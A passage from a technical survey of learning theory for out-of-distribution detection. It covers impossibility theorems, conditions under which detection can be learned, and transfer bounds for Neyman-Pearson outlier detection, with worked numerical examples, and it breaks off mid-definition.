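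Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for AUROC, which cannot be avoided this way because AUROC does not depend on π. Suppose there are two possible inputs, x and x′, and P_in puts half its probability on each. All outliers are at x in one allowed pair of distributions and at x′ in another. A score that ranks x′ above x has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first pair and 0.25 in the second. The opposite ranking reverses these values, and a tie gives 0.5 in both. Any score's two AUROCs add up to 1, so in one of the pairs its AUROC is at most 0.5, although 0.75 was possible. In-distribution samples don't help, because P_in is the same in both pairs. Fang and colleagues prove that learning over all pairs of distributions fails whenever two of the available scores rank some two inputs in opposite orders. Sample outliers might remove this obstacle by showing where the outliers fall.

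### Restrictions that make learning possible

One way to remove overlap is to allow only pairs of distributions with disjoint supports, meaning that they put probability on separate regions. Fang and colleagues show that detection still cannot be learned if the class of detectors has finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by some detector in the class, and some detector accepts infinitely many inputs.

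For example, suppose each detector rejects everything above some cut-off, all in-distribution inputs are at 2, and all outliers are at 1. The class can accept both points or reject both, but it can't accept 2 and reject 1. Again R*(0) = R*(1) = 0, while R*(½) = ½. In general, a class of finite VC dimension cannot produce every labeling of a large enough set of points. The proof uses a missing labeling, with P_in on the points to accept and P_out on the points to reject.

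Fang and colleagues then look for restrictions under which learning succeeds, such as having only finitely many possible inputs. With disjoint supports and a single class, detection is then learnable if and only if the hypothesis class contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This assumes that the hypothesis class can accept everything and can reject any given input. For neural networks of sufficient size, they prove that learning with disjoint supports is possible exactly when the input space is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. On a finite space, a learner can succeed by accepting the inputs it has already seen and rejecting all others. This guarantee is useful only when the sample is large compared with the number of possible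 inputs, so it hardly explains why detectors work on photographs.

Another restriction limits P_in to finitely many possible distributions, as when researchers test a method on a fixed list of image collections. In this case, if the input space is bounded, learning is possible if and only if each P_in has one detector that is nearly optimal both for it and for every outlier distribution paired with it. The excess error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n.

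In their most informative positive result, Fang and colleagues assume a finite measure under which an even mixture of P_in and P_out has a density between 1/b and b at every possible input. They also assume that some detector makes no errors and that a multiclass version of the VC dimension is finite for the class of detectors. Detection is then learnable, again at a rate of almost 1/√n.

In the single-class case, a learner without sample outliers can use volume instead. Among the detectors that accept the whole training sample, it chooses the one that accepts the least volume. The perfect detector also accepts the whole sample, so the chosen detector accepts no more volume than the perfect one. Suppose the chosen detector wrongly rejects a share ε of in-distribution inputs. P_in has a density of at least 2/b wherever it occurs, so the volume wrongly rejected is at most εb/2, and the volume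 wrongly accepted can't be larger than the volume wrongly rejected. Outliers have a density of at most 2b, so the detector misses at most a share εb² of them. With b = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it misses at most 4% of outliers.

The assumption takes the place of training outliers. It requires outliers to occur everywhere that in-distribution inputs do not, and to be spread fairly evenly. Photographs of pickups occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so b would have to be enormous.

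Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when the input space is closed and bounded and the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data are more than a fixed distance τ apart. In that case, a detector that rejects inputs far from their nearest training neighbours works. They say it is an open question whether outliers that closely resemble the training data can be detected.

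### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Garov and Chaudhuri take up that question with a weaker definition of success. In uniform learning, the usual kind, one sample size N(ε, δ) is enough for every allowed pair to bring the excess error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In non-uniform learning, the learner must reach the same accuracy with the same probability, but it determines when to stop drawing samples and may need far more for some pairs than for others. The builder can't know beforehand how many photographs to collect, but the learner will eventually stop.

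They consider pairs for which a perfect detector exists and let the learner return any detector, so learning cannot fail because the detector class is too small. They also treat π as known. This makes no difference when a perfect detector exists, because an error below ε·min(π, 1 − π) forces both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate below ε. The detector's error is then below ε at every π.

The main tool is a procedure that never accepts an outlier. Given a sample, it finds every allowed pair whose P_in could have produced that sample, and accepts only inputs that lie outside the outlier supports of all those pairs. The true pair is one of them, so every error is a false alarm. Learning succeeds if false alarms become rare as the sample grows.

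If the only restriction is that inliers and outliers have disjoint supports, the detector's errors do not become rare. Any point outside the sample could be an outlier, so the detector accepts only the sampled points. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other learner does much better, even in the non-uniform sense.

Suppose P_in is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with outliers far away at 2, and the learner almost always stops within M samples. Now change the pair so that P_in skips a gap much narrower than 1/M, and put all the outliers at one point y inside the gap. The sample will almost always look the same as before, so the learner returns the same detector. If its error is to be at most λ on the changed pair, it can accept y with a probability of at most about λ/π. This applies to every y, because the gap could have been anywhere. On the original pair, the learner therefore accepts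 on average at most λ/π of the interval, and its error is at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π). Since this must also be at most λ, we get

λ ≥ π(1 − π).

At π = ½, the learner makes errors on at least a quarter of inputs for some pair, compared with half if it accepted everything. This result also refutes a conjecture in the 2022 conference version of Fang and colleagues' paper, that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning if one detector in the class is nearly optimal for both kinds of error. The counterexample uses detectors that accept all but one point of the interval, a class with a VC dimension of 1.

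### Distance and smoothness

The counterexample depends on outliers that are extremely close to in-distribution inputs. If the in-distribution and outlier supports are more than τ apart, no outlier lies within τ of a training input, so the learner can accept everything within τ of any training input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this rule learns detection non-uniformly, and uniformly if every in-distribution support has diameter below a known R.

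The proof of the uniform result also gives a sample size. In n dimensions, it covers the region where P_in can lie with M cubes of side τ/√n, so that no two points in a cube are more than τ apart. One sample in a cube is enough for the learner to accept the whole cube. Cubes with probability below ε/M can be ignored, since their total probability is at most ε. About (M/ε)·log(M/δ) samples are enough to hit all the others with probability 1 − δ. M is at most (2√n·R/τ)^n. In two dimensions with R = 10τ, this bound is 800 cubes, and about 155,000 samples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. With the same R/τ, the bound for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image is about 10^9353 cubes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the supports may be well separated in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. Such representations can have far fewer dimensions, but the theorem then depends on the network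 mapping unfamiliar outliers away from the training data.

Learning is also possible without any fixed distance if the supports are disjoint and one of the densities is smooth. The condition is Hölder continuity, with constants C and γ known in advance:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ C · |x − x′|^γ.

If the outlier density is Hölder continuous with constant C and exponent γ, it is at most C·r^γ within a distance r of any in-distribution input, because it is zero at that input. Small balls around the training inputs therefore contain few outliers, which rules out the spike in the counterexample. On the number line with C = γ = 1, the density can't rise or fall faster than a slope of 1, so a gap of width 0.1 between in-distribution inputs holds at most 0.25% of the outliers.

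If P_in is the smooth one, its density is low near any outlier, so the learner can estimate the density and accept only regions where it is high. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that both versions are learnable non-uniformly, and uniformly for in-distribution supports of bounded diameter. This partly covers the case of outliers close to the training data, although the outliers must still never coincide with it.

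The table lists their results for learners that receive only in-distribution data.

| Allowed pairs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| Supports more than τ apart | Possible | Possible if the in-distribution supports have bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, P_in or P_out with a Hölder density | Possible | Possible if the in-distribution supports have bounded diameter |
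| Disjoint supports, convex in-distribution support, two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same, and P_in has a density | Possible | Impossible, even with bounded diameter |

If the support of P_in is convex, the natural learner accepts the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region containing it. This learner fails if P_in puts most of its probability on the edge of a disc, because the hull of a finite sample touches that edge only at the sampled points. If P_in has a density, the edge has zero probability and the hull fills the support as the sample grows.

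### A No Free Lunch theorem

Bounded diameter appears in the table because of a general theorem about uniform learning. Garov and Chaudhuri adapt the VC dimension to sets of pairs. A set of pairs shatters some points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, it contains a pair whose P_in support covers one group and whose P_out support covers the other. Their No Free Lunch theorem shows that uniform learning is impossible for any set of pairs that shatters arbitrarily many points, provided that the probabilities can be moved freely within the supports.

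To see why, fix any sample size N and take 3N shattered points. Choose 2N of them at random and spread P_in evenly over those, then spread P_out evenly over the other N. After N samples, at least N of the in-distribution points have not appeared. They are mixed with the N outlier points, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the two. Accepting all the unseen points misses every outlier, for an error of π. Rejecting them all rejects at least half of P_in, for an error of at least (1 − π)/2. Treating some points one way and some the other gives an average error no lower than the smaller of these. So every learner has an expected error of at least

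min{π, (1 − π)/2}

for some pair. When at most a third of inputs are outliers, this equals π, the error from accepting everything, so in the worst case the learner might as well not run a detector.

Pairs of distributions with supports more than τ apart can shatter points spaced 2τ apart along an infinite line, so separation alone does not give uniform learning. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of such points. The theorem is a worst-case result, however, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties or because benchmarks test something closer to an average case.

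### What training outliers change

Both sets of theorems cover learners that train without outliers. Fang and colleagues consider access to training outliers a strong assumption that may not hold in practice, and Garov and Chaudhuri study only learners with no information about the outliers.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) formalize detection with training outliers in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The learner receives n labeled inputs drawn independently from P_in and m unlabeled inputs drawn independently from P_aux. It must train a predictor that correctly classifies any test input from P_in and detects any test input from P_out as an outlier. This setup does not relate P_aux to P_out, and they note that the two can differ arbitrarily. Whether the problem can be solved therefore depends on what one assumes about how the two distributions are related.

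If P_aux = P_out, the task is ordinary binary classification, with samples from both classes. For a fixed π, a hypothesis class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. The excess error again shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), where n is now the size of the smaller sample, or like d/n up to a logarithmic factor if some detector makes no errors. The supports may overlap, and learning doesn't require a minimum distance, smoothness or a bounded region. In the example of the interval with a hidden gap, no amount of in-distribution data is enough to locate the point y, but the first training outlier is y itself, so the learner can reject that point, accept the rest and make no errors. An unknown π still matters when the distributions overlap, and the builder has to settle the trade-off by weighting the two kinds of error or setting a false-alarm limit.

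At the other extreme, P_aux is the same distribution for every allowed pair, so it gives no information about P_out. The learner could then sample the training outliers itself. The impossibility proofs of Garov and Chaudhuri also cover learners that use randomness, so their lower bounds still hold. With disjoint supports and no other restriction, every learner has an expected error of at least π(1 − π) on some pair, however many training outliers it receives.

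A constructed numerical example, not a result from the literature, shows the same effect when the distributions overlap. Region A contains the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and has probability 0.2 under P_in. Region B contains house numbers and has probability 0 under P_in. Half of all test inputs are outliers.

- In case 1, the outliers follow P_in restricted to A. They could be photographs of scale models that look exactly like the real vehicles.
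- In case 2, all the outliers lie in B.

The training outliers come from the same P_aux in both cases, say photographs of teapots.

A detector can reject all of B without adding any error, so it only has to choose what fraction q of A to reject. False alarms in A contribute 0.5 × 0.2q = 0.1q to the error. In case 1, the detector also misses a fraction 1 − q of the outliers, so its error is 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q. The best choice is q = 1, with an error of 0.1, so the excess error is 0.4(1 − q). In case 2, rejecting any of A only adds false alarms, so the best error is zero and the excess error is 0.1q.

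| Fraction of A rejected | Excess error in case 1 | Excess error in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The learner may choose q based on its samples, but the samples have the same distribution in both cases, so the average q is the same too. The larger of the two excess errors is smallest at q = 0.8, where both are 0.08. In at least one case, then, the learner's average excess error is at least 0.08, however many samples it draws and even if it knows P_in and P_aux exactly. If P_in puts probability a on A instead of 0.2, the same calculation gives a minimum of a(1 − a)/2, which is largest at a = 0.5, where it equals 0.125.

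This loss can remain even when the training outliers cover every place where test outliers could fall. Suppose P_aux puts half its probability on the scale models and half on the house numbers. As long as P_aux is the same in both cases, the argument still applies. Where outliers and in-distribution inputs overlap, the right decision depends on how common outliers are in that region, and a training sample that merely includes some of them doesn't determine that.

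With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the difficulty in this example disappears, because rejecting all of B and a quarter of A is optimal in both cases. It returns if the outliers instead follow P_in restricted to either A or another region A′ that also holds 0.2 of P_in. A learner that knew the right region could use the whole 5% there and detect 25% of the outliers, while one that doesn't know can guarantee only 12.5%, by dividing the 5% equally between the two regions.

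To do better, the builder needs a reason to think that P_aux rules out some of the possible outlier distributions. A large, varied set of photographs does not provide one through size alone. Between the two extremes, guarantees depend on how closely P_aux and P_out are related. For example, Kalan and Kpotufe derive rates of this kind for training on one outlier distribution and testing on another, and the bound of Wang and colleagues grows with the distance between P_aux and P_out.

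## Transfer from one outlier distribution to another

Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) work out how much outliers can help when they are related to the ones that matter but not the same. In one of their examples, a hospital has a handful of scans of a rare cancer and thousands of scans of a similar one. Their other examples are malware from a different infected device and laboratory simulations of a rare event.

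The learner receives n_0 inputs from P_in, n_S training outliers from P_aux and n_T outliers from P_out, where n_T may be zero. (S and T stand for source and target, as in transfer learning.) The learner must choose a detector from a fixed class, with a false-alarm rate of at most α plus a slack of order 1/√n_0. The slack is needed because the learner can only estimate the false-alarm rate. Within this limit, the detector should miss as few test outliers as possible. Excess error counts only missed test outliers, as in the theory without transfer, because α already limits false alarms. The slack can make excess error negative, in which case it counts as zero.

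### Different outliers with the same best detector

When P_in = N(0,1), training on outliers from N(4,1) gives the best detector for outliers from N(2,1) at the same false-alarm limit, although half of the N(2,1) outliers lie below 2 and only 2% of the N(4,1) outliers do. The likelihood ratio between N(a,1) and P_in is e^(ax − a²/2), which increases with x for every positive a. The best detector therefore flags every x above a cut-off, and that cut-off depends only on the false-alarm limit.

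Kalan and Kpotufe contrast this with ordinary classification, which minimises the total number of errors. If outliers make up half the data, the best cut-off is a/2, which is 2 for N(4,1) and 1 for N(2,1). A classifier trained on N(4,1), with its cut-off of 2, misses 50% of the N(2,1) outliers, whereas a cut-off of 1 would miss 16%.

The equivalence fails when the variance changes. Suppose the training outliers come from N(1,1) and the test outliers from N(1, 0.5²). An input at 3 is then four standard deviations from the mean of the test outliers but only three from the mean of P_in, so it is more typical of the in-distribution data. The likelihood ratio for the test outliers peaks at 1.33 and falls on both sides, so with a 5% false-alarm limit the best detector rejects only the interval from 1.18 to 1.49. It detects 19% of the test outliers. The best detector for the training outliers rejects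 everything above 1.645 and detects 10% of the test outliers.

In more than one dimension, transfer also depends on the direction of the outliers. Suppose P_in is the standard Gaussian in the plane and the training outliers are centered at (2, 0) with the same spread. The best detector rejects inputs whose first coordinate is above 1.645, and it is also best for outliers centered at (4, 0). If the test outliers are centered at distance 2 from the origin in a direction 45 degrees away, it detects 41% of them, while a detector for that direction would detect 64%. At 90 degrees it detects 5%, no better than rejecting inputs at random. Two randomly chosen directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so two outlier distributions are much less likely to share a best detector by chance there than on the number line.

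### The level-set condition

Scott (2019) gave an early version of this result in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*. Domain adaptation means learning from labeled examples of one distribution to classify inputs from another. Earlier work measured success by expected loss, and Scott argued that a criterion like Neyman-Pearson's allows stronger guarantees. According to Kalan and Kpotufe, he assumed that the likelihood ratio for the training outliers is a monotone function of the ratio for the test outliers. In the Gaussian example, the ratio for N(4,1) is e^(−4) times the square of the ratio for N(2,1), so thresholding either ratio gives the same detectors. Scott showed that in some such cases, learning from the training outliers comes arbitrarily close to the best detector as the sample grows.

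Kalan and Kpotufe weaken the assumption. A level set of a ratio is the set of all inputs where the ratio is at least some λ, which is the set a Neyman-Pearson detector rejects. Their Proposition 3.6 assumes that, for each of the two ratios, some λ gives a false-alarm rate of exactly α. The proposition states that every best detector for the training outliers is also best for the test outliers if and only if the level set of the training outliers' ratio with false-alarm rate α is also a level set of the test outliers' ratio, ignoring differences of probability zero. The two ratios can therefore order inputs differently within the rejected set and within the accepted set, as long as both give the same rejected set at the α in use.

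The proposition needs one more restriction, because training cannot determine how a detector should classify inputs in a region where neither P_in nor P_aux has any probability. Kalan and Kpotufe therefore consider only detectors that reject every input with p_in(x) = 0, which causes no false alarms.

In one of the paper's examples, the restriction makes a large difference. P_in has a triangular density on the interval from −2 to 2, with its peak at 0. Training outliers are uniform between 1 and 2, and test outliers are uniform between 4/3 and 8/3. The false-alarm limit is 1/32. (The paper gives 1/16, which does not match its cut-off of 1.5.) A detector that rejects only inputs between 1.5 and 2 reaches this limit and is optimal for the training outliers, detecting half of them. It detects only 37.5% of the test outliers, because half of them lie above 2. Rejecting everything above 1.5 has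 the same false-alarm rate and detects 87.5%.

On the number line it is easy to reject everything outside the range of P_in, but for photographs this may be most of the problem. A builder has only samples from P_in, and the theorems of Garov and Chaudhuri show that finding its support from them requires assumptions such as a minimum distance or a smooth density. Neural networks do not automatically reject inputs outside the support. For example, the discriminator trained on house numbers accepted uniform noise.

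### The transfer exponent

Even when two outlier distributions share their best detector with the test outliers, one may reveal it much faster than the other. Kalan and Kpotufe measure this with the outlier transfer exponent, which they adapt from work on ordinary classification. Let h_S be the detector in the class that misses the fewest training outliers within the limit α. If several tie, h_S is the one that misses the most test outliers. The exponent is ρ if there are constants C and r above zero such that every detector h in the class with a false-alarm rate of at most α + r satisfies

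[P_out(h accepts) − P_out(h_S accepts)]^ρ ≤ C · [P_aux(h accepts) − P_aux(h_S accepts)],

where negative differences count as zero. In other words, a detector that misses a share ε more of the training outliers than h_S does can miss at most (Cε)^(1/ρ) more of the test outliers. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1 percentage point for ρ = 1, 10 points for ρ = 2 and 32 points for ρ = 4.

In their example, P_in is N(−1,1), test outliers are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and training outliers have the density ρx^(ρ−1) on the same interval. Each detector rejects the inputs between some t and 1. The false-alarm limit α is about 13.6%, the rate at t = 0, so the best detector for both kinds of outlier rejects the whole interval. A detector with t above zero misses a share t of the test outliers and t^ρ of the training outliers, so the exponent is exactly ρ, with C = 1.

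For ρ = 1 the two distributions are the same. For ρ = 4 the training outliers are concentrated near 1. A detector with t = 0.3 then misses 30% of the test outliers but only 0.8% of the training outliers, so a sample of 100 training outliers will often contain none that it misses. The training outliers have positive density everywhere above 0, but they are scarce near 0, the edge of the region that the detector should reject. According to Kalan and Kpotufe, this scarcity near the boundary of the best detector makes a source slow to learn from.

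The example only illustrates the definition. Its detectors differ in a single cut-off, so a builder who knew P_in would choose t = 0 from the false-alarm limit, without any outliers. The exponent affects learning when the class contains detectors that the builder cannot rank using that limit alone.

The definition includes the constant r because a learner that estimates its false-alarm rate may return a detector whose true rate is slightly over the limit α. Suppose one such detector has a false-alarm rate of α + 0.02, misses the same share of training outliers as h_S, and misses 40 percentage points more of the test outliers than h_S does. For r below 0.02, the definition excludes this detector. For larger r, no finite exponent satisfies the inequality, because the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is positive.

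### How much a sample of training outliers is worth

Write Δ for the excess error of h_S itself, the share of test outliers that the best detector for the training outliers misses beyond the necessary minimum. In the example with unequal variances, Δ is about 0.09. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that, for any class with VC dimension d of at least 3 and any α below one half, no learner that keeps its false-alarm rate close to α can guarantee an average excess error smaller than a constant times

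min{ Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_T)^(1/2) }.

The guarantee must hold for all distributions with transfer exponent at most ρ under which h_S has excess error at most Δ. The paper also gives a learner that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The term (d/n_T)^(1/2) is the error from learning on test outliers alone, the same √(d/n) as in the theory without transfer. The other expression is the error from learning on training outliers. Its second part shrinks as n_S grows, but Δ does not. With no test outliers, only this expression applies, so the worst-case error remains of order Δ however many training outliers the learner has. With Δ = 0 and ρ = 1, a training outlier is as useful as a test outlier.

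The table shows how quickly the value falls as ρ rises, for d = 10, n_S = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0. The figures omit constants and logarithms.

| ρ | (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)) | Training outliers needed to halve it | Test outliers that give the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 4 times as many | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 16 times as many | about 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 256 times as many | about 180 |

Δ limits the value of training outliers in a similar way. If d is 10 and Δ is 0.1, about 1,000 test outliers are as good as any number of training outliers.

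### Why no learner can do better

The lower bound uses cases that a learner can rarely distinguish from the samples. For small d, the proof uses three inputs x0, x1 and x2 that the class can label in every possible way. P_in puts probability 1 − 2α on x0 and α on each of the others, so the false-alarm limit allows a detector to reject x1 or x2 but not both. Outliers occur only at x1 and x2, and the learner has to find out which of the two is slightly more common among them.

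For example, suppose ρ is 2 and the test outliers fall 60% on the more common input and 40% on the other. The construction then puts 52% of the training outliers on the more common input and 48% on the other. A detector that rejects the wrong input misses 60% of test outliers when it could have missed only 40%, an excess of 0.2. Its excess on training outliers is 0.04, which is 0.2², as required when ρ is 2. Detecting a difference of size δ between two frequencies takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, so identifying the more common input would take about 25 test outliers or about 625 training outliers.

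In general, if the excess on test outliers is ε, the learner needs about 1/ε² test outliers or 1/ε^(2ρ) training outliers. Kalan and Kpotufe choose ε just small enough that neither sample suffices, so the learner picks the wrong input with some fixed probability. For larger d, they use about d/2 such pairs of inputs, and in each pair one input is more common than the other. The outliers spread over all the pairs, so each pair gets only about 2n/d of them, and d/n replaces 1/n in the rate.

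Coverage in the example is nearly perfect. At every point, test outliers are at most 1.15 times as common as training outliers, so a detector's miss rate on test outliers is at most 1.15 times its miss rate on training outliers. This bound does not help the learner choose between two detectors that perform almost equally well on the training outliers. In the N(4,1) example, by contrast, coverage is poor but the best detector transfers perfectly.

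The term Δ comes from a separate construction that keeps P_aux fixed and changes only P_out, like the two-case argument for learning with uninformative training outliers. The training outliers therefore carry no information about the right choice, and the error depends only on n_T until it reaches Δ.

### Choosing between the two samples

A builder who knew ρ and Δ could calculate which sample gives the smaller error and discard the other. Kalan and Kpotufe show that a simple rule does as well without using either value. The learner first finds the detectors whose false-alarm rate on the in-distribution sample is within the limit, with a little slack. From these it picks h1, which misses the fewest training outliers, and h2, which misses the fewest test outliers. It returns h1 if h1's miss rate on the sample of test outliers is no more than h2's plus an allowance of order √(d/n_T), and otherwise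 returns h2.

The proof has two steps. First, if h1 is at least as good as h2 on the test distribution, then with high probability h1 trails h2 by at most the allowance on the sample, and the rule returns h1. If h1 is worse than h2, either choice is at least as good as h1. So the result is never worse than h1, whose error the first expression in the bound describes. Second, the rule returns h1 only when it is within the allowance of h2, so the result is also never much worse than h2.

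The allowance is necessary because the learner chose h2 for its results on the same outliers now used to test it, which gives h2 an unfair advantage in the comparison.

The constants in this theorem are large. It guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α + ε_0, where ε_0 is the square root of 128(d·log n_0 + log(8/δ_0))/n_0 and δ_0 is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. For d = 10, a million in-distribution inputs and δ_0 = 0.05, ε_0 is 0.135, so if the limit α is 5%, the guaranteed bound is 18.5%. Reducing ε_0 to 0.01 requires about 250 million inputs. These are worst-case figures, and actual false-alarm rates are likely to be much closer to α.

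### A version that a network can train on

The 2023 rule directly minimises the number of missed outliers. This count changes in jumps as the detector changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, and an exact search is usually infeasible. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) replaces the count with a smooth surrogate loss φ. Its detector gives each input x a number h(x) and rejects the input if h(x) is zero or more. An in-distribution input contributes φ(h(x)) to the loss and an outlier contributes φ(−h(x)). In the experiments φ(z) is e^z, so an in-distribution input contributes 0.05 if h(x) = −3 and 2.7 if h(x) = 1.

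The loss on every false alarm is at least 1, so the average loss on in-distribution data is at least the false-alarm rate. Keeping that average under α therefore keeps the false-alarm rate under α. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because even a detector with no false alarms exceeds a loss limit of 0.05 if its typical in-distribution output is −2.

The new procedure also combines the two samples instead of choosing one. It minimises the loss on the training outliers among detectors that stay within the false-alarm limit and whose loss on the test outliers is close to the lowest achievable on that sample. The bound has the same form as before, with a term in n_S that depends on ρ, a term proportional to Δ, and an alternative of order 1/√n_T. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, replaces the VC dimension. For networks with bounded weights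 and inputs, this complexity shrinks like 1/√n, so the theorem covers them.

The guarantee covers only the excess in surrogate loss, which can be small even when the excess in missed outliers is not. Its constants are also too large for the sample sizes that Kalan and colleagues test. Even if the class had no complexity, the term in n_T would exceed the largest possible loss until n_T reached about 470 (for a guarantee that holds with 85% probability), and the main experiments use 50 test outliers.

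To run the procedure, Kalan and colleagues train about a dozen networks on a weighted sum of the three losses. The weight on the training outliers runs from 0 to 100, and for each value the algorithm adjusts the weight on in-distribution data until the false-alarm rate is close to α. The algorithm keeps the networks whose miss rate on the test outliers is within 0.5/√n_T of the lowest (7 percentage points when n_T = 50). It then returns the one of these that misses the fewest training outliers.

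They tested this on four numerical datasets. In ClimSim, which comes from climate simulations, the test outliers are moments of heavy rain in one region and the training outliers are heavy rain in neighbouring regions. The second dataset is NASA weather data for places in the United States and Africa, so far apart that the researchers expected no useful relation. In the third, which contains credit records, the test outliers are borrowers aged 36 or younger who fall seriously behind on a payment, and the training outliers are older borrowers who do. The last is synthetic and uses Gaussians in 15 dimensions, with training and test outliers from the same distribution. Each run used 50 test outliers, 2,500 training outliers and 4,000 in-distribution inputs. The table gives the share of new test outliers missed, averaged over ten runs, with a false-alarm limit of 10% for the credit data and 5%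 for the rest.

| Data | Test outliers only | Training outliers only | Both pooled | Choice of one, after the 2023 rule | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimSim, first region | 29% | 40% | 39% | 30% | 26% |
| ClimSim, second region | 26% | 22% | 22% | 23% | 18% |
| NASA weather | 40% | 70% | 72% | 40% | 37% |
| Credit records | 83% | 83% | 84% | 82% | 57% |
| Gaussians | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% | 45% |

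The 2025 algorithm has the lowest miss rate on every dataset except the Gaussians. Its main strength is that it never does badly, whereas training on the 2,500 related outliers alone is among the best options for the Gaussians and among the worst for the NASA data. Someone building a detector would not know beforehand which case applies. However, the algorithm's lead over training on test outliers alone is only 3 points for both the first ClimSim region and the NASA data, about the size of the reported spread between runs (3 to 5 points).

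The credit result is harder to interpret. A detector that rejected a random 10% of borrowers would miss 90% of the outliers, so the alternatives, which all missed 82% to 84%, barely worked. Oddly, the 2,500 older defaulters provided little information alone but helped a lot when combined with 50 younger ones. Difficulty in training the other networks may explain part of the gap.

The Gaussian column for the older rule shows why the allowance matters. Both the rule and the network trained on test outliers alone missed 60%, while the network trained on the other, larger sample missed only 42%. The implementation has no allowance and returns whichever network does better on the 50 test outliers, even though one of the two was trained on them. If each of the 15 coordinates shifts by 0.5, as the results suggest, the best possible detector misses about 39%, so the network trained on the larger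 sample was nearly optimal.

On ClimSim, adding training outliers while keeping n_T at 50 soon stopped helping. Kalan and colleagues attribute this to Δ, since the best detector for one region's heavy rain is not quite the best for another's.

### When the in-distribution data also changes

These results assume that the source and the target have the same P_in, but a hospital that borrows scans of a similar cancer may also get healthy scans from a different machine. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. When the two distributions differ, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate on the source's in-distribution data may have a much higher rate on the target's, and a small target sample is not enough to rule this out. With 40 in-distribution target inputs and a true false-alarm rate of 10%,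 the estimated rate has a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

Their procedure starts with the detectors that do well on the small target sample. It then finds the lowest limit on the source's false-alarm rate, no lower than α, that at least one of them meets, and discards the detectors that exceed this limit. In their Gaussian illustration, this step helps if the source's in-distribution data lies closer to the outliers than the target's does, because detectors with too low a cut-off then raise many false alarms on the source data. If the source's data lies farther away, the step eliminates no detectors. Finally, the procedure uses the source's outliers to choose among the remaining detectors.

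The bound replaces the transfer exponent with a transfer modulus, which is the largest excess error on test outliers among all detectors with excess error of at most ε on training outliers. In the example with density ρx^(ρ−1), the modulus is ε^(1/ρ). A second modulus does the same for false-alarm rates. If the two in-distribution sources are identical, the earlier bounds follow. Kalan and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can find the detector in polynomial time if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is true of linear models but not of neural networks.

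They tested the procedure on heavy rain again, with 40 target samples of each kind, 50 to 950 source samples of each kind and a false-alarm limit of 10%. When the source was informative, the procedure kept the false-alarm rate close to the limit, exceeding it by less than training on the target alone did, and missed fewer outliers. When the source was uninformative, the procedure performed about as well as training on the target alone.

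### What the bounds leave open

Both ρ and Δ depend on miss rates under P_out, so a builder without test outliers cannot estimate either. The selection rule does not require knowing them, but it does require a sample of test outliers on which to compare detectors. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that trains on teapots and will later receive pickups, n_T is zero and the rule can only return the detector that suits teapots. More teapots reduce the term (d/n_S)^(1/(2ρ)) at an unknown speed and leave Δ unchanged. The experiments with 50 test outliers suggest that labeling even a few dozen of the outliers that arrive in use helps a great deal.

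The bound can also be uninformative for deep networks, because the VC dimension d tends to grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If d is 11 million and n_S is one million, d/n_S is 11 and the bound on the share of missed outliers is above 1 for every ρ. Networks of this size do learn useful detectors from far fewer outliers, so their success must depend on properties of the data and the training procedure that neither d nor ρ describes.

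## Error bounds that depend on the distance between training and test outliers

The bounds of Kalan and Kpotufe depend on whether the same detectors do well on both training and test outliers. Other bounds add a penalty for the difference between P_aux and P_out to the error on the training data. This penalty is useful to a builder who can lower it by changing the training outliers, and the training methods proposed with these bounds are designed to do that.

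### A bound set by the worst detector that fits

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao and colleagues treat detection as a two-class problem. They count every input outside the region of P_in as an outlier, so the two classes never overlap, and they assume training outliers occupy part of the outlier region. The training data mix P_in and P_aux, and the test data mix P_in and P_out.

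Let h* be the detector in the hypothesis class with the lowest test error. Call a detector "fitting" if no other detector in the class has a lower expected error on the training mixture. For m training inputs, Theorem 1 gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any detector h in the class:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + T(h) + D + R_m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) + β.

- T(h) measures how far h is from a fitting detector, and it goes to zero as training succeeds.
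- D is the largest share of test inputs on which a fitting detector disagrees with h*.
- R_m is the Rademacher complexity of the class.
- β is four times the test error of h*, which no amount of training can remove.

To define the Rademacher complexity exactly, draw m inputs and toss a coin for each to get a label σ_i of +1 or −1. Write h(x) = +1 if h accepts x and −1 if it rejects x. Then

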